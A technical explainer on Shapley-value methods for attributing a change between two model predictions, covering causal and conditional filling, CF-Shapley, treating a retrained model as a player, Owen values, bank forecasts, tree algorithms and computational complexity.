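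Two inputs may also be correlated because of a hidden common cause. If an infection raises both lactate and heart rate, knowing the lactate still helps to predict the heart rate, so conditional filling would credit lactate with a rise it didn't cause. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) avoids this by filling in the heart rates that would occur if someone set the lactate to its new value, rather than those usually seen in people with that lactate. The analyst can combine this filling with any choice of orders. *shapr* (2025), a package for R and Python, offers both options but requires the user to supply a partial causal order and state which groups of inputs have hidden common causes. Chen and colleagues note that nobody knows the causal graph in the vast majority of applications.

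Putting effects before their causes instead tests whether a cause matters other than through those effects. Frye and colleagues simulated a university that admitted fewer women only because more of them applied to the more competitive department. When department came before gender in the ordering, gender contributed nothing. Gender did contribute in a second simulation, where unrecorded referrals favoured men.

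The order in which inputs are added can also follow time. Frye and colleagues explained a model that detects epileptic seizures from one second of brain activity, recorded in 178 steps. When the steps were added in time order, a step's importance fell by a factor of about 100 after the first 25 steps, because later steps added little new information. Ordinary Shapley values spread the importance over the whole second. Time order has a further advantage when explaining a change in a patient's risk. If the record shows that lactate rose before heart rate, the patient was actually in the state that combines new lactate with old heart rate. The record doesn't prove that the lactate caused the rise in heart rate.

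### Explaining the model or explaining the world

Researchers disagree about whether an explanation should respect these links. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that it should not. They distinguish a person's real characteristics from the numbers entered into the algorithm. A person's real weight affects their real BMI, but typing a different weight into a computer does not change the BMI field. The model's output depends only on the numbers entered, so an input's effect can be found by changing that number and leaving the others as they are. This requires no knowledge of causes outside the computer. The same reasoning supports keeping unswitched inputs at their old values, with one reference input instead of many.

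Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues reply that unconditional filling runs the model on inputs unlike those it was trained on, and they call the result "garbage-in-garbage-out". They also show that it can hide bias. They trained a neural network to predict income, then adjusted it to reduce its dependence on sex. The two versions made the same predictions for 98.5% of the data. With unconditional filling, the contribution of sex was zero in the adjusted version, while conditional filling gave similar explanations for both. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes a more extreme attack, in which models relied only on sensitive features such as racial background for realistic inputs, but behaved differently on other inputs so that those features got no credit.

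The experiments on each side don't show which kind of filling is correct, because each side judged accuracy by its own definition. Janzing and colleagues tested linear models and defined an input's true contribution as its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is what unconditional filling gives. Aas and colleagues defined it by conditional filling. In one of their tests, with three Gaussian inputs and a linear model, unconditional filling was less accurate than every conditional method once the correlation exceeded 0.05.

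The income example suggests that each side is right about a different question. The adjusted network may hardly use the sex field, but its predictions still vary with sex through other inputs. An engineer looking for a bug needs to know which fields the model uses, while a regulator looking for discrimination needs to know what the predictions vary with. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) likewise concludes that neither kind of filling is right in general and that the choice should depend on the application.

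Keeping the old values seems the better default for explaining a change between two predictions. This method starts from the earlier prediction and gives unchanged inputs an attribution of zero, whereas conditional filling guarantees neither property. The analyst should still check for impossible mixtures of old and new values and group the inputs responsible where that makes sense.

### CF-Shapley: attributing a change in a real system

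Sometimes the question is about the world, for example when a company asks why one of its business measures changed. Sharma, Li and Jiao (2022) developed CF-Shapley for such questions in *The Counterfactual-Shapley Value*. It requires a causal graph of the system and a fitted equation for each quantity in it. Each equation includes a noise term for whatever the rest of the equation doesn't explain.

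The method starts from the later state and asks what the measure would have been if some inputs had kept their earlier values. It answers in three steps:

1. Work out each noise term for the later day, by subtracting the fitted value from the observed one.
2. Set the chosen inputs back to their earlier values.
3. Recompute everything that depends on them, with the same noise terms.

Let Y(S) be the result when the inputs in S go back to their earlier values. The contribution of input X is

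φ_X = Σ weight(S) × [ Y(S) − Y(S ∪ {X}) ]

where the sum runs over every set S without X and the weights are those of the ordinary Shapley value. Because step 3 recomputes the dependent quantities, they never keep values that contradict the inputs. Causal Shapley values average over the possible noise, whereas CF-Shapley keeps the noise of the day in question, because it explains a single event.

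The contributions sum to Δ only if the noise has the same effect on both days. Suppose a measure equals 2x plus noise. Last week x was 10 and the noise was 3, so the measure was 23. Today x is 14 and the noise is 4, so the measure is 32. With x back at 10, today's measure would have been 24, so x contributes 8 of the 9-point rise and the change in noise accounts for the remaining point. To keep this remainder small, Sharma and colleagues recommend choosing an earlier time with similar conditions, such as the same day of the previous week.

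They applied the method to the system that matches advertisements to searches on Microsoft's Bing. The measure was the average number of matching ads per search, and the inputs were the number of searches and the supply of ads in each of about 250 categories. They first tested the method on simulated data with ten categories. In each simulation they roughly doubled the searches or the ads in two categories, chosen so that one category should clearly matter more, and checked whether the method ranked it first.

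CF-Shapley was right nearly every time for changes in ads and 70–80% of the time for changes in searches. None of the other methods, including ordinary Shapley values and a causal version that averages over the noise, did better than the 50% expected from guessing. However, each setting had only 20 simulations, and those two Shapley methods used a model that predicted the overall measure directly and whose errors were larger. Much of CF-Shapley's advantage may therefore come from modelling each category separately.

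On the real system, the contributions came within 0.10% of the actual change on every day from 15 November to 28 December 2021. On 4 December the measure was about 1% higher than a week earlier. Ads had raised it by 6.5% and searches had lowered it by 5.6%. Searches about hobbies and leisure accounted for 1.7 points of that fall. 4 December is International Cheetah Day, and in the search logs cheetahs accounted for over 70% of the category's extra searches. Few ads matched searches in this category, so the extra searches lowered the average.

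The cheetah story is plausible and would have been hard to find from the overall figure. But Sharma and colleagues looked for it only after they had the contributions, and someone who searches the logs of 250 categories can probably find a story for many results. They acknowledge that the real data had no correct answer to compare against, so the simulations are the only direct test of accuracy.

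## When the model changes as well as its inputs

Hospitals and banks retrain their models, and sometimes they do so between the two predictions that someone wants to compare. Let F₁ be the old model and F₂ the new one, and let a be the earlier input and b the later one. The change is then

Δ = F₂(b) − F₁(a)

The methods described so far run a single model. Their contributions sum to F₁(b) − F₁(a) or to F₂(b) − F₂(a), and usually neither of these equals Δ.

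Suppose the hospital retrains the patient model while the patient is getting worse, and the new version doubles the interaction between heart rate and lactate:

F₁ = 5 + 2h + 3l + hl + 4g

F₂ = 5 + 2h + 3l + 2hl + 4g

| Model | Earlier input (1, 1, 2) | Later input (3, 2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 19 | 31 |
| New | 20 | 37 |

The doctor saw the risk rise 18 points, from 19 to 37. On the old model, the Shapley values are 7 for heart rate and 5 for lactate. The remaining 6 points are the effect of replacing the model, measured at the later input. On the new model, the Shapley values are 10 for heart rate and 7 for lactate, and the remaining 1 point is the effect of the replacement measured at the earlier input.

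Budhathoki and colleagues solve this by making the model a player. When it switches, F₂ replaces F₁. This is the same as adding an input that records the model version, so the earlier proofs still apply. The contributions sum to Δ, and the model gets zero if the two versions always give the same predictions. This is awkward for ordinary SHAP, because an average prediction would have to mix the two versions in some arbitrary proportion. Using the earlier input as the reference avoids this problem, because the old version is then the obvious starting point.

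### Two players or many

The simplest game has two players, the model and the whole input. There are two walks, and averaging them gives

model = ½ [F₂(a) − F₁(a)] + ½ [F₂(b) − F₁(b)]

input = ½ [F₁(b) − F₁(a)] + ½ [F₂(b) − F₂(a)]

For the patient, the change in model accounts for 3.5 of the change in prediction (the average of 1 and 6), and the change in input accounts for 14.5 (the average of 12 and 17). The calculation uses what the new model would have predicted an hour ago and what the old model would predict now, so the hospital must keep a working copy of the old model.

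Budhathoki and colleagues accept a single walk when the changes have a natural order. For example, when a hospital replaces its model, it could run both versions on the same input and attribute the difference between their predictions to the model alone. As with any change split into steps, the results may differ from those of a single comparison between start and end.

To find out which inputs mattered, the analyst can make each input a separate player alongside the model. Heart rate then gets 8.67 points, lactate 6.17 and the model 3.17. The model's contribution has fallen from 3.5, although the model and the patient are the same, because 2 of the 18 points appear only when heart rate, lactate and the model have all switched. The model gets half of those points with two players and a third with three. If a joint effect needed nine inputs and the new model, the model's share of it would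 fall from a half to a tenth.

### Linear models and the earnings study

This problem doesn't arise for linear models. Let βᵢ be the old coefficient of input i and βᵢ′ the new one. The contributions are

input i = ½ (βᵢ + βᵢ′) × (bᵢ − aᵢ)

model = Σ ½ (aᵢ + bᵢ) × (βᵢ′ − βᵢ)

These are the same averaged weights as in Kitagawa's formula for comparing two populations. Budhathoki and colleagues prove that the two-player game and the game with every input as a player give the same results here. Inputs in a linear model don't interact with one another, so every joint effect involves only one input and the model.

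These formulas were applied to 595 heads of US households who reported their earnings in both 1976 and 1982. A separate linear regression for each year predicts the logarithm of earnings from inputs such as education, experience, occupation and weeks worked. Summed over everyone, the contributions attribute about 76% of the total rise in the predictions to the changed model and 24% to changed inputs. Experience contributed the most of any input, and education contributed nothing because nobody's education had changed.

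The study reports that earnings grew by about 9%, but this is growth in the logarithm of earnings. If the average logarithm started at 6, for example, a 9% rise would mean earnings went up by about 70%. The person with the largest increase went from 6.2 to 8.3, which the study describes as a rise of 34% but is roughly an eightfold rise in dollars. Changes in this person's inputs contributed more to the rise than the change in the model, mainly because weeks worked rose from 40 to 50 and experience from 3 years to 9.

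The 76% is hard to interpret. Budhathoki and colleagues connect it to the shift from manufacturing to services, and point out that the coefficient for white-collar work fell from 0.43 to 0.26. But a lower coefficient reduces the predicted earnings of white-collar workers, so it can't explain a rise. Other coefficients must have raised predictions by more than this one lowered them. Inflation is a likely reason, since prices rose quickly in those years and the study mentions no adjustment for it. The model player gets credit for every change in the relationship between inputs and earnings, even those unrelated to the labour market.

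The study supports its use of linear models with an R² of about 0.99, but this may not mean that the regressions explain nearly all the variation in earnings, as it normally would. The published formulas have no constant term. If the regressions had none either, R² probably measures the improvement over predicting zero, and almost any model would do well by that standard when the true values are around 6 or 7.

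When the models are only estimates of how the world works, errors in them also affect the contributions. Budhathoki and colleagues tested this by simulating 100 pairs of known models and fitting new models to 2,000 samples from each. The contributions were close to the true ones when the known models were linear, but much less reliable when they were polynomials with interactions. They suggest refitting the models on random subsets of the data to get confidence intervals. These errors don't matter if the question is only why a hospital's software gave a different number, because the software itself is being explained.

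### When both players get zero

Budhathoki and colleagues give an example in which the model and the input both change, but neither gets any credit. The model changes from F₁ = x to F₂ = −x, and the input changes from 1 to −1. The prediction is 1 both times, so Δ is 0.

| Order of switches | Model | Input | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model first | −2 | +2 | 0 |
| Input first | +2 | −2 | 0 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0 |

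Here the effects cancel inside each player's average, unlike in the earlier skin sensor example, where contributions of +5 and −5 cancelled but were both visible. *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem and defines a requirement called success, under which at least one player must get a non-zero value whenever some coalition has a non-zero worth. Shapley values can fail this requirement, but they always meet it if switching another player never lowers the worth. In this example, switching either player alone lowers the worth to −2. Reporting the interaction separately would show an effect of −2 for each player alone and an interaction of +4.

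Budhathoki and colleagues call such cases contrived, but one could easily arise if a laboratory began to record the same measurement with the opposite sign and the hospital retrained its model to match. Zero would then be the right answer, since only the notation changed. A change of units gives a much worse result. Suppose a model adds 0.1 points of risk per mg/dL of glucose, and the laboratory switches to mmol/L, in which a reading of 180 becomes 10. The retrained model adds 1.8 points per mmol/L, so glucose adds 18 points both times. Yet the formulas for linear models attribute 0.95 × (10 − 180) = −161.5 points to the input and 95 × 1.7 = +161.5 to the model. Both hybrids are meaningless because each applies a model to a reading in the wrong units. The analyst should convert the readings first, or treat the model and its data format as one player.

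### Attributing changes in bank forecasts

Banks have a strong reason to make the model a player, because they often change it along with everything else. Mei and Lin consider two kinds of forecast. One is for CCAR, the US Federal Reserve's annual review of whether large banks have enough capital to survive a severe recession. The other is for CECL, an accounting standard that requires banks to set aside money for the losses they expect over the life of their loans. The players are:

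- the portfolio, a file of loans with their balances, collateral and credit ratings
- the economic scenario, including paths for unemployment, house prices and interest rates
- the versions of the models
- business assumptions, such as planned new lending
- overlays, which are adjustments that staff make to the models' output

Each hybrid is a full forecast, for example last year's portfolio and models under this year's scenario. Some hybrids may not run. A new model may need data fields that the old portfolio file lacks, as in the example with units, and an overlay may be valid only for the scenario that managers approved it for. Mei and Lin recommend combining such inputs into one player. This makes the explanation less informative, since large effects within a player called "models and data" can offset each other and go unnoticed.

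The model can also be split into several players. In *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites*, Mei and Lin (2026) calculate expected loss from separate models of default, loss severity and early repayment. They mainly compare forecasts with actual outcomes, but note that the method works equally well for comparing two versions of the same set of models.

Three component models give eight combinations to evaluate. Each took at most one or two seconds for 40,000 loans over 24 months, because the calculation only recombines outputs the bank has already stored. Changing the portfolio or the scenario is much slower, because the component models have to run again.

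### Keeping groups together with Owen values

A bank may want a total for each main group of inputs and a breakdown within each group. Owen values, which Guillermo Owen introduced in 1977, provide both. Like Shapley values, they average over walks, but only those that finish switching one group before starting the next. The groups can come in any order, and so can the members within each group.

Each of these walks still runs from the earlier prediction to the later one, so Owen values sum to Δ. The values within a group also sum to the Shapley value the group would get as a single player, which isn't generally true of ordinary Shapley values.

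In the patient example, heart rate and lactate form one group, and the retrained model forms its own group. The model therefore changes either before both inputs or after both. Each input's Owen value is the average of its Shapley value under the old model and its Shapley value under the new one.

| Method | Heart rate | Lactate | Model | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model only | 7 | 5 | No such player | 12 |
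| New model only | 10 | 7 | No such player | 17 |
| Shapley, three players | 8.67 | 6.17 | 3.17 | 18 |
| Owen, inputs grouped | 8.5 | 6 | 3.5 | 18 |

The model gets 3.5, as in the two-player game, and would get the same however many inputs the group contained. Owen values are therefore the better choice when the main question is whether the patient or the model changed.

*Why Groups Matter* (Chen, Chen and Ye, 2024) gives another argument for groups. A credit model might use the number of payments up to three months late and the number more than three months late. Replacing the first input with the total number of late payments would give the model the same information. In the paper's example, the predicted probability of default rises from almost 0 to almost 1 after 40 very late payments and an increase in a third input, although either change alone would have been enough to cause that rise.

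With the first pair of counts, only one payment input changes, so it gets half of the rise and the third input gets the other half. With the second pair, both payment counts go from 0 to 40. Any of the three inputs could now cause the rise alone, so each gets a third, and the payment inputs together get two thirds. If the payment inputs form a group, together they get half in both cases, because their counts switch at the same time and the group's total is computed without running the model on a mix of old and new counts.

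Grouping also reduces the number of hybrids. Twenty inputs have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 hybrids without groups, but only 976 when divided into four groups of five. In 2⁴ = 16 of these, every group is either fully old or fully new. In the rest, one group is partly switched. There are 4 choices for that group, 30 ways to switch some but not all of its members, and 8 possible states for the other three groups, which gives 4 × 30 × 8 = 960. Mei and Lin's general formula gives the same total. If each forecast took an hour, the grouped calculation would take about six weeks on one machine and the ungrouped one about 120 years.

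Mei and Lin stress that this saving comes from using a different rule, so Owen values are not a quick way to calculate Shapley values. The two are the same if every group has one member, but can differ otherwise. Owen values can break the symmetry axiom because, as Naudot and colleagues explain, two players with identical effects may get different amounts if they belong to different groups. For F = xyz, with all three inputs rising from 0 to 1, grouping x with y gives them 1/4 each and gives z 1/2, although the three inputs play the same role.

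A bank therefore needs to justify its choice of groups. Mei and Lin say it should define them before it sees any results, and base them on real operational or economic relationships. Otherwise, staff could try several groupings and report the one that makes their model look best. Their paper on forecast runs reports no numerical results, so it does not show how much the grouping matters for a real bank.

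### Changes between versions of a language model

*Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026) sets out ten requirements for explaining why a language model behaves differently after an update. They include measuring both versions in the same way, ruling out changes that any similar update would cause, and testing causes by intervening on the model. In the paper's main example, training a small model on bad medical advice reduced how often it recommended urgent care in emergencies from 29.0% to 10.8%, while training it on good advice caused no significant drop. Shapley attribution with the model as a player meets few of the ten requirements. If both versions receive the same prompt, every word gets zero and the model gets the whole change, which is correct but explains nothing about the update. Ciaperoni and colleagues instead subtracted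 the old version's integrated gradients from the new version's, and found that the word "mild" had gained the most influence in one prompt. They regard this as only a correlation, so for causal evidence they copied the old version's internal activations into one layer of the new version, which brought the rate back up to 22.6%. An analyst could also make each layer a player and switch its weights from old to new, and the contributions would sum exactly to the change. But this would involve running networks with a mix of old and new layers, which nobody had trained, and separating the effect of the bad advice from that of further training would still require a comparison with the model trained on good advice.

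## What exact computation costs

An exact calculation needs the model's prediction for every hybrid input. With k changed inputs there are 2ᵏ hybrids, because each input can have either its old or its new value. The analyst already has the predictions for two of them, the earlier and later inputs, so Mei and Lin count 2ᵏ − 2 new model runs. The remaining work is about k × 2ᵏ⁻¹ subtractions, since each input can switch after any of the 2ᵏ⁻¹ coalitions of the others.

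Running every walk separately would take far longer. Twenty inputs have 20! possible orders, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, but the walks all draw on the same set of 1,048,576 hybrids. A hybrid with ten of the twenty inputs switched lies on more than 13 trillion walks, so running the model on it once and saving the result avoids trillions of repeated runs. The times below assume a millisecond per run.

| Changed inputs | New runs | Subtractions | Walks | Time for the runs |
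|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 62 | 192 | 720 | 0.06 seconds |
| 10 | 1,022 | 5,120 | 3.6 million | 1 second |
| 20 | 1,048,574 | 10.5 million | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 17 minutes |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 16 billion | 2.7 × 10³² | 12 days |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 22 trillion | 8.2 × 10⁴⁷ | 35 years |

The practical number of players depends on how fast the model runs. If a bank's forecast takes an hour, five players are manageable because they need only 30 runs, but fifteen would need 32,766 runs, or almost four years. Splitting the runs across several machines shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation.

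At the other extreme, Budhathoki and colleagues report that their method finishes within minutes for up to 30 inputs. Because they also count the model as a player, 30 inputs produce about two billion combinations. Finishing in ten minutes would require 3.6 million predictions per second, which is realistic only for very simple models or hardware that processes many hybrids at once.

Storing every prediction can exhaust memory before running time becomes the limit. The analyst can avoid this by adding each prediction to running totals as soon as the model produces it. The prediction for a coalition of s players enters the Shapley value of each member with weight (s − 1)! (k − s)! / k!, and that of each non-member with weight −s! (k − s − 1)! / k!. In the patient example, where only heart rate and lactate changed, the hybrid with the new heart rate gives a risk of 25. This adds 12.5 to the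 total for heart rate and subtracts 12.5 from the total for lactate.

### Only the changed inputs count

Unchanged inputs are dummy players, so k is the number of inputs that changed. If six of a model's 200 inputs changed, exact computation needs only 62 new runs.

An ordinary SHAP explanation rarely benefits from this, because the other patients in the dataset differ in nearly every input. Chen and colleagues also point out that, of the three usual ways to fill in absent inputs, only a single reference lets an analyst compute the worths exactly. The other two require estimating an average over a population.

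When few inputs have changed, the exact calculation can take fewer model runs than sampling. DeltaSHAP averages over 25 random orders by default. With six new measurements, each order passes through five hybrids between its two ends, so 25 orders take 125 runs unless the software reuses results. The exact calculation takes 62 runs, one for each possible hybrid. It still takes fewer runs than 25-order sampling with seven new measurements, but not with eight.

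Derived inputs can cancel the reduction in computation. If a model uses the latest heart rate and its average, maximum and trend over the past day, one new reading can change all four inputs. Treating everything computed from the same measurement as a single player avoids this problem.

Grouping inputs makes exact calculation feasible for long time series too. In *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers*, Hertel, Pütz and colleagues (2025) forecast a week of hourly electricity demand from the previous week's demand, the weather and the calendar. They trained their model, SHAPformer, to make forecasts with whole groups of inputs missing. On data from a German grid operator, it computed exact SHAP values over all subsets of the groups in 0.6 seconds. For a similar model, a standard sampling method took 484 seconds to approximate the values without grouping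 and 3.5 seconds with it, so most of the speedup came from grouping. SHAPformer explains a forecast relative to one made with no inputs, so explaining the change between two forecasts would require subtracting one explanation from the other.

### Models with few interactions

Some models don't need exponentially many runs. In a linear model, each input's contribution is its coefficient times its change, so no new runs are needed. If the model is a sum of functions of single inputs, switching each input alone gives its contribution, so k runs are enough.

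The same idea extends to models in which no interaction involves more than m inputs, because every larger group then has a surplus of zero. The analyst runs only the hybrids with up to m switched inputs, calculates the surpluses from them, and splits each surplus equally among the group's inputs. With 20 changed inputs, this takes 210 runs if only pairs interact and 1,350 if triples also interact. For a fixed m, the number of runs grows as a power of k instead of exponentially.

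If inputs interact only in pairs, averaging one walk with its reverse gives the exact Shapley values in even fewer runs, only 38 for 20 inputs. On each walk, the input of a pair that switches last gets the pair's surplus. Reversing the walk swaps their order, so each gets half on average, as the Shapley value requires. The method fails when three inputs interact, because the one in the middle is never last and gets none of the surplus instead of a third. The contributions still sum to Δ, so checking the total won't detect the error. If the analyst instead calculates the surpluses for single inputs and pairs, their sum will usually differ from Δ when larger interactions exist.

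### Decision trees

A decision tree compares one input at a time with a threshold until it reaches a leaf, which holds the prediction, so an interaction can't involve more inputs than there are comparisons on the longest path. The mortality model in *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), for example, adds up the outputs of 6,765 trees, each with at most four comparisons on a path. Evaluating every hybrid with up to four of its 79 inputs switched would still take about 1.6 million runs. For a single reference input, the paper gives a much faster algorithm that doesn't run the model on hybrids. Laberge and Pequignot prove the algorithm correct in *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022).

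The algorithm uses additivity twice. The contributions for an ensemble are the sums of the contributions for its trees, and each tree is in turn a sum over its leaves. A leaf with value v adds v to the prediction if the input reaches it and 0 otherwise. To reach the leaf, an input must pass every comparison on the path. For each comparison there are four possibilities:

- Both the old and the new value pass, so the comparison makes no difference.
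- Neither value passes, so no hybrid can reach the leaf, and the leaf contributes nothing.
- Only the new value passes, so a hybrid reaches the leaf only after this input has switched.
- Only the old value passes, so a hybrid reaches the leaf only before this input has switched.

If one comparison on a path requires an input's old value and another requires its new value, no hybrid can reach the leaf.

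Now suppose that p inputs must have their new values and q must have their old ones. A walk visits the leaf only if all p switch before any of the q, which happens in p! q! / (p + q)! of all orders. The last of the p inputs to switch brings the walk to the leaf and gets +v. The first of the q inputs to switch takes it away and gets −v. Each of the p inputs is equally likely to be last, and each of the q is equally likely to be first, so the average amounts are

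input that must be new: v × (p − 1)! q! / (p + q)!

input that must be old: −v × p! (q − 1)! / (p + q)!

For example, a small decision tree might predict a patient's risk in percentage points. It first checks glucose, and a value of 200 mg/dL or more leads straight to a leaf of 70. Otherwise it checks whether lactate is below 2 and then whether heart rate is below 100. If both are high, it also checks whether temperature is below 38 °C. Within an hour, glucose rises from 150 to 170, lactate from 1 to 3, heart rate from 90 to 120 and temperature from 37 to 39 °C. The predicted risk rises from 10 to 60.

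| Leaf | Must be new | Must be old | Lactate | Heart rate | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | None | Lactate, heart rate | −5 | −5 | 0 |
| 20 | Heart rate | Lactate | −10 | +10 | 0 |
| 24 | Lactate | Heart rate | +12 | −12 | 0 |
| 36 | Lactate, heart rate | Temperature | +6 | +6 | −12 |
| 60 | All three | None | +20 | +20 | +20 |
| Total | | | 23 | 19 | 8 |

The contributions sum to 50, the change in the risk. Glucose gets zero although it changed, because its old and new values are both below 200. Temperature matters only when lactate and heart rate are both high. It then adds 24 points to the risk, and its contribution is a third of that, 8 points.

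The algorithm finds all these amounts in one pass through the tree. It keeps one list of inputs that must take their new values and another of inputs that must take their old values. When an input's old and new values lead to the same branch, the algorithm follows only that branch, so it never visits the leaf of 70. When they lead to different branches, it follows both, adding the input to the new list on the new value's branch and to the old list on the old value's branch. If the input is already on a list, it follows only the branch that matches that list.

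For a tree with I comparisons, L leaves and d inputs, Laberge and Pequignot give a running time proportional to I + L × d. The version in the SHAP library passes the contributions back up the tree, which makes the running time proportional to the number of nodes, I + L. In the mortality model, a tree has at most 31 nodes, and a single prediction visits at most five. If every path has the full four comparisons, explaining a change exactly therefore visits at most about six times as many nodes as one prediction.

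The algorithm runs once for each reference. According to *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023), the library's documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 references, so using only the earlier input reduces the computation by a factor of 100 to 1,000. The user can supply that input as a reference dataset with a single row. Without a reference dataset, the library explains the difference from an average prediction instead of the difference from the earlier prediction.

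Software often stores a categorical feature, such as a patient's ward, as one column of zeros and ones per category, so a move from surgery to general medicine changes two columns. Switching them separately creates a patient who is in both wards or in neither. Laberge and Pequignot provide a version that switches the columns together, which the SHAP library did not support when they wrote.

The scale also matters, because many tree ensembles add up log-odds. *Explainable AI for Trees* notes that there is no simple way to adjust the exact contributions when log-odds are converted to probabilities. The fast algorithm therefore gives exact contributions in log-odds, but exact contributions in percentage points generally require running the hybrids. A forest that simply averages its trees' probabilities does not have this problem.

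If the hospital has retrained its trees between the two predictions, computing Owen values with all the inputs in one group takes only two passes, one through the old model and one through the new.

### Which models are intractable with one reference

No comparable shortcut is likely to exist for every model. A problem is tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard problem would make it possible to quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check, which most experts think impossible. A co-NP-hard problem is at least as hard as confirming that such a problem has no solution, and a #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions.

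*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) classifies models separately for a single reference and for a distribution. With a single reference, exact Shapley values take polynomial time for linear regression, decision trees and tree ensembles that sum their outputs. For tree ensembles that take a majority vote, even deciding whether an input's contribution is positive is NP-hard. The corresponding question is co-NP-hard for recurrent neural networks with ReLU units, which read a sequence step by step. For networks with sigmoid units, no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = co-NP, which would be very surprising.

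The hardness proof for majority votes turns a standard NP-hard problem into the computation of a Shapley value. The problem is to decide whether any assignment of some true-or-false variables satisfies m conditions at once. In the proof, every variable changes from false to true between the two predictions, as does one extra input, so each hybrid input contains one possible assignment. The ensemble has one tree per condition, which votes yes if the condition holds and the extra input has switched to true, and m − 1 trees that always vote no. The majority is therefore yes exactly when all m conditions hold and the extra input has switched. Switching the extra input changes the prediction on some walk only if some assignment satisfies all the conditions, and the extra input's Shapley value is positive in exactly that case.

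For sigmoid networks, Marzouk and colleagues start from a weighted vote, where deciding whether a given voter can never affect the outcome is co-NP-complete. A single steep sigmoid unit can reproduce such a vote, so the argument also covers logistic regression when the output is a probability. When the output is in log-odds, the same model is linear and its contributions can be computed without new model runs.

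These theorems describe how worst-case computation grows as more inputs change. Small calculations are still manageable. If six inputs changed, 62 new runs give the exact answer for any of these models.

### What changes with a distribution

Many of the earlier hardness results are about averages over a distribution and do not automatically apply to a single reference. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) assumes that the inputs are statistically independent and proves that computing SHAP values for a model is then exactly as hard as computing its average prediction. Given the SHAP values, the average follows from efficiency. Conversely, one can recover the SHAP values by calculating the average prediction under several distributions and solving a set of linear equations.

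This makes SHAP values tractable for linear regression, trees, sums of trees and factorization machines, a type of regression with interactions between inputs. Computing them is #P-hard for sigmoid networks and for logistic regression that outputs a probability. A single reference is the special case in which each input has only one possible value. The tractability results therefore carry over to a single reference, but the hardness results do not, so Marzouk and colleagues needed separate proofs.

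Conditional filling is much harder to compute. Van den Broeck and colleagues show that it can be NP-hard even for a model that returns one of its inputs, when the other inputs all depend on that one. With a dataset as the distribution, it is #P-hard for every type of model named above, including linear regression and single trees. For these two, using a single reference or an ordinary average over the dataset takes polynomial time. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations under Markovian Distributions* (2024) shows that conditional filling remains tractable for trees when each input depends only on the one before it.

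Computing SHAP values can be hard even for very simple models. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) proves that it is #P-hard for binarized neural networks with one hidden layer when all inputs are equally likely. In *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations*, Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2021) studied logical formulas that are true if at least one of several combinations of conditions holds. They prove under standard assumptions that, even with two conditions per combination and no negations, no efficient algorithm can reliably estimate SHAP values to within a small percentage of their true size. Deciding which of two features has the larger SHAP value is also intractable.

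This rules out a small relative error, but not a small absolute one. An estimate within one percentage point of the true contribution may be easy to get when that contribution is far below a point, and it would be good enough for most doctors.

### Exact results for larger neural networks

Computing Shapley values for a particular neural network can be much easier than in the worst case. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) introduces VeriSHAP, an algorithm that considers together all the coalitions that include certain inputs and exclude certain others. It uses methods from neural network verification to find lower and upper limits on an input's effect that hold for every coalition in the set.

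VeriSHAP multiplies these limits by the total Shapley weight of the set. If the set fixes s of the other inputs, r of them as switched, the weight is

1 / [ (s + 1) × C(s, r) ]

where C(s, r) is the number of ways to choose r inputs out of s. Adding the results over all the sets gives limits on the input's Shapley value. The algorithm then splits a set in two by fixing one more input and repeats the calculation. It stops when the limits meet or are close enough, which can happen long before it has examined every coalition.

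Boetius and colleagues tested VeriSHAP on networks trained on tabular data, averaging over 100 references. Ordinary enumeration was faster for up to about a million coalitions, but ran out of memory on a 48-gigabyte graphics processor beyond that. VeriSHAP found exact values for up to 2²⁵ (about 34 million) coalitions in a little over five minutes. For one dataset with 2⁶⁰ coalitions, it took 13 seconds to put every value within 10% of the network's output. But it failed to find tight limits for three datasets with fewer than 60 inputs, so the number of inputs alone doesn't determine the difficulty.

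They also used VeriSHAP to explain how a network classified an image of a handwritten digit, divided into 64 squares, with an all-black image (every pixel zero) as the single reference. This game has 2⁶⁴ coalitions, and VeriSHAP solved it exactly in 34 seconds because the network's output was the same for many of them. This may be partly because images of handwritten digits like this one are mostly black, so many squares were the same in the image and the reference.

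## Approximating the contributions with fewer model runs

When too many inputs have changed for an exact calculation, the analyst can estimate the Shapley values from a sample of the hybrids. In the simplest method, permutation sampling, the analyst picks B random orders, runs the model along each of these walks, and averages the amounts credited to each input. The predictions at the two ends are already known, so a walk with k changed inputs takes k − 1 new runs and the estimate takes B(k − 1). With 20 changed inputs and 25 walks, that is 475 runs, compared with over a million for the exact values.

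Let Cᵢ(b) be the amount that input i gets on walk b. The estimate is

φ̂ᵢ = (1/B) Σ_b Cᵢ(b)

This estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over all possible samples is the Shapley value. Each of the k! orders is equally likely on each draw, so the expected value of Cᵢ(b) is the average over all orders, which is φᵢ by definition. Averaging B such amounts does not change the expected value.

The estimated contributions sum to exactly Δ for any B, even B = 1, because the amounts on every walk sum to Δ. If the estimate for one input is too high, the estimates for the others must be too low by the same amount in total. The analyst therefore can't use the total to judge whether there are enough walks.

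### Measuring the error

The spread of an input's amounts across the walks is a better guide to accuracy. Mei and Lin recommend reporting a standard error for each input:

SEᵢ = √[ Σ_b (Cᵢ(b) − φ̂ᵢ)² / (B(B − 1)) ]

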